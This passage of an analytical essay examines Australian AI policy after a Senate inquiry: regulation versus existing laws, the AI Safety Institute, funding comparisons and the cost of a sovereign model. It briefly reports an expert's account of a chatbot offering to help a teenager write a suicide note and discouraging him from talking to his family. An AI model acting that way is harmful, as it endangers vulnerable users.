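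The committee cited neither Walsh nor the UNSW AI Institute's Submission 59 in its chapter on regulation. The omission is most striking in the passage on oversight bodies. There the committee gave most space to the Kingston AI Group, chaired by Anton van den Hengel of the University of Adelaide. The group wanted an AI audit body to act as a central authority for business and government, rather than fixed requirements in legislation. It argued that because most AI companies are overseas, Australia would do better to hold them to their own statements about their products, as it does with food. The committee also listed seven other supporters of an oversight body, including the technology company Infosys and the campaign group Australians for AI Safety.

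Walsh may have had more influence through the Expert Group, whose advice could have shaped the September proposals that the committee then chose among.

### Dropping the guardrails

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian Government gave up on a dedicated AI Act and decided to rely on existing laws, which it described as robust and largely technology neutral. Existing regulators would be responsible for AI in their own fields. The government had already dropped the permanent advisory body in August. It replied to the committee in March 2026 that it would build on existing laws, which amounts to rejecting the first recommendation. The next two recommendations were about how an AI Act should define high-risk AI, so they no longer applied.

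This was a considerable change from September 2024, when the government wrote that the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It said then that many laws assume a human makes the decision, and that people might struggle to get redress if they could not find out how a system worked. Both problems apply to the woman whom the hiring software ranked 1,400th. Parliament has dealt with a small part of the second problem. A privacy amendment it passed in late 2024 will require many organisations to disclose in their privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, that they use software to make or help make significant decisions about people. She would still have to read the retailer's privacy policy to learn this, and the policy wouldn't include her ranking.

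AI policy had changed overseas too. In January 2025, Canada's bill lapsed and President Trump revoked the American executive order that the committee had cited. The Australian government's position was now closer to the Coalition's dissent than to the report that its own senators had supported.

The government did create an AI Safety Institute, which can test models and advise ministers and regulators but is not itself a regulator. Witnesses at the August 2024 hearing had specifically asked for an AI safety institute. Soroush Pour, head of the AI safety company Harmony Intelligence, called for Australia to create one "urgently" in a statement carried by Medianet, and warned that inaction could be catastrophic. According to AAP's *AI on a budget*, Pocock asked at a Senate hearing why the institute would receive so little funding compared with similar institutes in Britain and Canada. The industry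 minister, Tim Ayres, replied that it would have comparable features and could address the risks.

Walsh attacked the government's approach at the National Press Club in Canberra on 25 February 2026, where his case for new laws was much clearer than in the reports of his Senate evidence. Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms* reported that he criticised the decision to drop dedicated AI laws and accused the government of going against international trends. UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026) reported that he asked why Australia should do without the new AI laws that other countries were making. His claim held for the EU and for South Korea, whose AI law took effect in January 2026, but Canada and the United States had moved away from such laws.

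He also argued that AI causes new harms that nobody foresaw when parliament wrote the existing laws. His main example was Adam, a teenager who took his own life after talking to ChatGPT. According to Medianet, Walsh said the chatbot had offered to help Adam write a suicide note and had discouraged him from speaking to his family. Walsh also cited OpenAI figures showing that 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users showed signs of planning to harm themselves.

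The chatbot example supports the committee's third recommendation better than the hiring tool does. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use under almost any definition, but a general-purpose chatbot might fall outside a law based only on intended uses, since nobody sells ChatGPT as a counsellor. If the law treated the underlying model as high-risk, OpenAI would have to test it for such conversations and monitor them. Existing consumer law might allow a family to sue, but only after the harm had occurred.

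Michael West Media's *Warning of ‘supercharged harm’ from unregulated AI* quoted Walsh as fearing he would be back in three or four years saying "We tried to warn you". He blamed technology companies' financial incentives and their dominance of the political debate. According to ABC News' *AI Expert Warns Australia Is Unprepared for 'Supercharged' Harms* (2026), he also wanted the government to have independent advice on AI. News that the permanent advisory body had been scrapped had become public the day before. Independent advisers would be a more modest reform than the central regulator he had raised in 2024, because ministers can ignore advice.

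In its March 2026 response, the government was still relying on existing laws instead of an AI Act. But it has backed an Opposition proposal for a joint select committee on AI, with members from both houses of parliament. The committee will examine, among other things, whether existing laws are adequate, according to the Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The government changed its answer to that question between 2024 and 2025.

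## Public investment and the risk of missing out

Dudley-Nicholson reported that Walsh told the senators Australia was ahead of some other countries in AI research but needed to invest more in models, datasets and deployments. "The biggest risk Australia faces is the risk of missing out," he said. He added that the government of every other "G12 nation" was investing billions of dollars in AI research and development, while Australia's was not.

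Walsh had made this argument about a year earlier, during the government's 2023 consultation. In *How should Australia capitalise on AI while reducing its risks?*, he wrote that Australians were still waiting for the government to put "millions (or even billions) of dollars" into fundamental research.

### The comparison with other governments

"G12" is an odd choice. The Group of Twelve is a group of industrial countries, including Australia, whose central banks cooperate, and people rarely use it to compare research budgets. Walsh may have said G20, or the reporter may have misheard him, and only the Committee Hansard could settle it. The difference matters because the G20 includes Argentina, Indonesia and South Africa, and it's hard to believe that each of those governments was spending billions on AI research. It's much easier to support the narrower claim that several comparable governments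 were spending far more than Australia's.

Seven months earlier, according to Riley's *Toby Walsh calls for investment push on sovereign AI*, Walsh had put Australia's planned federal spending at $124.1 million over six years and Britain's at around 20 times as much. He reckoned Britain was three times Australia's size, which makes British spending roughly seven times as much per person. In July 2024 Anton van den Hengel, chair of the Kingston AI Group, told the same Senate inquiry that Canada and South Korea had spent billions and Singapore "another billion", as the University of Adelaide's *AI is the technology of our time* (2024) reported.

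These comparisons depend on what counts as AI spending. Walsh's $124.1 million appears to be the $124 million for the previous Coalition government's 2021 AI Action Plan, so it probably left out ordinary research grants. The Australian Government later counted $362 million in AI grants from the Australian Research Council, two medical research funders and a program that pairs companies with researchers. Adding these grants would bring Australia's total to $486 million, compared with about $2.5 billion for Britain, whose total may also omit grants. Walsh was right that the gap was large, but it was probably smaller than his figures implied.

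### The $39.9 million

A week before the hearing, the government had handed down a budget that included $39.9 million over five years for the "safe and responsible" adoption of AI. iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) reported that $21.6 million of this was for the National AI Centre and a new advisory body, which the government later dropped. Another $15.7 million was for developing AI policy, and Policy Commons lists the remaining $2.6 million as being for dealing with national security risks.

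The package contained nothing for research grants, computing power or training a model. It came to about $8 million a year, which industry associations called "negligible", according to Information Age's *Profound disappointment over budget's AI funding*. Simon Bush of the AIIA complained to the senators that none of it would go to industry.

Some critics overstated the package's focus on regulation. In Macquarie University's *Could Australia be left behind in the AI revolution?*, the data scientist Amin Beheshti said that Australia was essentially spending money to regulate other countries' advances. But more than half of the package was for the centre and the advisory body, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2024-25* describes the centre as the government's flagship for engaging with industry. The centre supports businesses by helping them use AI, though this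 is not the kind of support Walsh wanted most.

### Research, adoption or an Australian model

Public investment in AI could mean a grant to a robotics laboratory, free advice for a dentist who wants to automate her bookings, or a billion-dollar computer for training a chatbot. A government could sensibly pay for any one of these and refuse the other two.

Walsh wanted more research funding. His mention of "deployments" suggests that he also wanted businesses to use AI more, but he didn't think adoption was enough. In October 2023 he argued that "adopters don't get the rewards that creators do" and don't get to choose what the technology does. Bush also warned the senators about falling behind, but his complaint was about slow adoption. It would largely be resolved if every Australian company bought good American software, which would not address Walsh's concern.

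It is less clear whether he wanted an Australian foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that other people can adapt to their own uses. Investing in "models" could mean that, or it could mean small models that read X-rays. His 2023 proposals were for people and computers. He wanted $300 million to train 2,000 PhDs in AI, when the consultancy PwC put the world's total at about 10,000. He also wanted public investment in computing power, similar to Britain's £900 million plan. The training would have cost $150,000 per graduate, which is cheap if graduates stay in Australia, but the proposal as Riley described it included nothing to keep them there.

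### Whether regulation gets in the way

Walsh saw no conflict between investing in AI and regulating it. Riley's account of Walsh's 2023 article describes regulation as critical to building a local AI industry, and in May 2024 Walsh asked the senators for both investment and regulation. Bush thought regulation was taking up too much of the government's attention. In its submission, the AIIA put encouraging innovation and productivity first among the aims of any AI regulation.

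Walsh was right about the money. A regulator costs millions of dollars a year and he wanted research spending in the billions, so cancelling the regulator would barely help pay for the research. Bush had a better point about compliance costs. According to the Australian Senate's final report, about 85 per cent of Australian AI companies have 50 or fewer employees, and a company that size would find ten legal duties much harder to meet than Google would. The committee's recommendations are in tension on this issue. It wanted the government to support local AI, but it also wanted the law to treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, including any that an Australian start-up might build.

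Other researchers shared Walsh's view that Australia was too slow both to invest in AI and to regulate it. Brookes reports in *AI inaction will hollow out economy, experts warn* that the Kingston AI Group, made up of 14 AI professors, complained of low investment and slow regulatory reform. The group said the failure to encourage responsible adoption had become an existential threat to the national economy.

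### Sovereign AI capability in the final report

The committee discussed investment in the third chapter of its final report, mostly under the heading "sovereign AI capability". Witnesses used the term in different ways. The national science agency, CSIRO, told the committee it means being able to use a technology productively without any inputs from other countries. By that standard almost no country has it, since so many depend on imported chips. In a separate report, CSIRO used a looser test, whether a country could carry on if a foreign company made its model too expensive, withdrew it or suddenly changed it. Australia could pass that test without building its own model if it had people who could switch to another one.

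Many submissions called for more capability, broadly defined. The Pawsey supercomputing centre and Curtin University's data science institute came closest to Walsh's argument. They told the committee that many countries were investing heavily in national AI programs while Australia's spending was relatively low. CSIRO warned that one foreign firm could dominate the market, and La Trobe University thought Australia's renewable energy would give it an advantage in running large computing facilities.

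Van den Hengel argued that Australia should build a large language model mainly to create the infrastructure for an AI industry. He called the model itself "a subsidiary benefit". Without such an industry, he feared, foreign AI products could disrupt mining and agriculture and send the profits overseas, as Google, Facebook and Uber had done in other fields. He also noted that Australia ranked 93rd of 133 countries for economic complexity, just below Uganda. The ranking is weak evidence about AI, because it measures the variety and sophistication of a country's exports, and iron ore makes up a large share of Australia's.

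The Australian Research Data Commons, which supports the use of data in research, objected that a second-rate model would not deliver the promised benefits. It considered a wholly Australian model unfeasible because the country lacked the infrastructure and expertise. Van den Hengel's argument partly answers the first objection, since engineers would learn from building even a mediocre model. But if the aim is skilled people and fast computers, the government could pay for those directly, as Walsh had suggested in 2023.

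### What a model would cost

At the hearing on 21 May, Senator Pocock asked Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney about the cost of a sovereign model. According to InnovationAus, Davis said Australia could accept the leading American models, use weaker open-source models, or develop its own. The article put the computing cost of a sovereign capability at around $100 million.

The committee's report gives two very different figures, both from CSIRO:

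| Approach | Servers | Cost of servers | Total with other costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train a model like OpenAI's from scratch | 1,250 | $563 million | close to $1 billion |
| Adapt an existing model using Australian data | 50 | about $22.5 million | about $100 million |

Each server holds eight specialised Nvidia chips and cost about $450,000 in 2024, which gives the $22.5 million in the second row. The first row is based on an outside estimate that OpenAI had used 10,000 such chips, a number the company had not published.

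The estimates treat other costs, such as data centres and storage, inconsistently. These make up less than half of the total for the large model but more than three-quarters for the small one. Fixed costs may explain some of the difference, but both totals are best read as orders of magnitude. The $100 million would also pay for an Australian version of somebody else's model rather than an all-Australian one. This version would cover local law and slang better than the original but might inherit its flaws.

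Even witnesses who saw benefits in a local model didn't want the government to build it. Van den Hengel wanted public money to support private developers. Davis advised against a "moonshot-style effort" and wanted independent experts to first study whether the idea was feasible. Monash University thought no Australian project could compete with the large technology companies and proposed an open model built by an international group of governments and public research bodies.

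### Recommendation 4

The committee agreed with the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, which argued that Australia has no comparative advantage in general-purpose models because they need huge amounts of data and money. The Commission preferred smaller, specialised models and applications built on top of foreign ones. This is sound advice about where Australian companies are likely to profit, but it doesn't address Walsh's worry that adopters have no say in what the technology does. A hospital that runs an Australian application on an American model still depends on the American company.

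In recommendation 4, the committee asked the government to "continue to increase" its financial and other support for sovereign AI capability, focusing on existing areas of comparative advantage and "unique First Nations perspectives". It set no amount or deadline. The word "continue" implies that support was already rising adequately, which Walsh would have disputed. The reference to First Nations is a little surprising, because the chapter had mentioned Indigenous Australians only in a line about using AI to help traditional owners care for country.

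The committee cited neither Walsh nor the UNSW AI Institute's Submission 59 in the chapter or its footnotes. It used other evidence from the same day's hearing. It relied most on Davis, who had sent a long written answer on the cost of sovereign models, listed in Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*. Walsh had sent no written answers, so the senators could draw only on his spoken remarks and his institute's submission.

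### The government's reply and its spending

The Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply in the House of Representatives on 1 April 2026. It answered recommendation 4 together with several others, without saying whether it accepted the recommendation. It mostly agreed in substance, since it described Australia's strength as "niche, high-value AI applications" in fields such as health care and agriculture. It also offered guidance to help Indigenous businesses adopt AI, a good deal less than the committee's wording on First Nations suggested.

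Besides the $362 million in grants, the government listed $47 million to train graduates, $17 million for centres that help smaller businesses adopt AI, and $5 million for trials in schools. It also listed $1 billion for critical technologies under the National Reconstruction Fund, but that sum covers other technologies as well as AI. The government described all of these as existing support.

The new commitments were smaller or had no stated amount. In December 2025 the government announced an "AI Accelerator", a round of funding for partnerships between businesses and researchers, with projects in 2026 and larger research centres in 2027. The government did not say in its reply how much this would cost. It listed $29.8 million over four years for the AI Safety Institute, then $7.9 million a year. That is close to the yearly rate of the 2024 package that industry had called negligible, and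 none of it is for building AI.

Private companies were spending far more. The government reported US$6.7 billion of investment in Australian data centres in 2024, the second-highest total in the world, and said the centres could support Australian models. The centres could do this, but a foreign owner can rent the computers to whoever pays most.

### Walsh's demands in 2026

At the National Press Club in February 2026, Walsh accused the government of "not investing in the upsides" of AI as well as failing to regulate its harms, Information Age reported. According to UNSW, he said that over five years Canada had invested about six times as much in AI as Australia, and Singapore fifteen times as much. Singapore has less than a quarter of Australia's population, so on these figures it invested more than 60 times as much per person. Fifteen times the government's $362 million in grants would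 be over $5 billion, so Walsh must have counted much more Singaporean spending than van den Hengel's figure of a billion, or much less Australian spending than the government does.

He now wanted more money for all research and development, which he said had fallen to a historic low of 1.68 per cent of GDP. He wanted to double it to match other countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Doubling would bring Australia to 3.36 per cent, above the OECD average of about 2.7 per cent. That is fairly close to Sweden but well short of South Korea, the two models he named in the version of the speech that Michael West Media previewed. Doubling would also cost more than $40 billion a year. Much of that would have to come from companies, because the government could not fund it all through the budget.

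The day before the speech, the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, had made a similar argument to Walsh's. He warned that hands-off policy would leave Australia to "rent the platforms, import the intelligence, and export the profits", and said the country must build AI at home. Walsh replied that Australia would do so only if the computing power, people and data were in the country.

In September, International Business Times' *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (2026) reported that experts were still making much the same complaint, warning about limited investment in supercomputers and reliance on foreign cloud companies. But in *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI*, Shen (2026) argued against the government trying to catch up at the frontier, saying the country "can't brute force its way" there.

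In October, local technology companies told a parliamentary committee that the government should buy from them, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements (Hendry, 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). They did not want Australia to rely solely on American companies training their models in the country. Government contracts would give local firms income without a new grants program, but public servants might have to use worse products and taxpayers might have to pay more.
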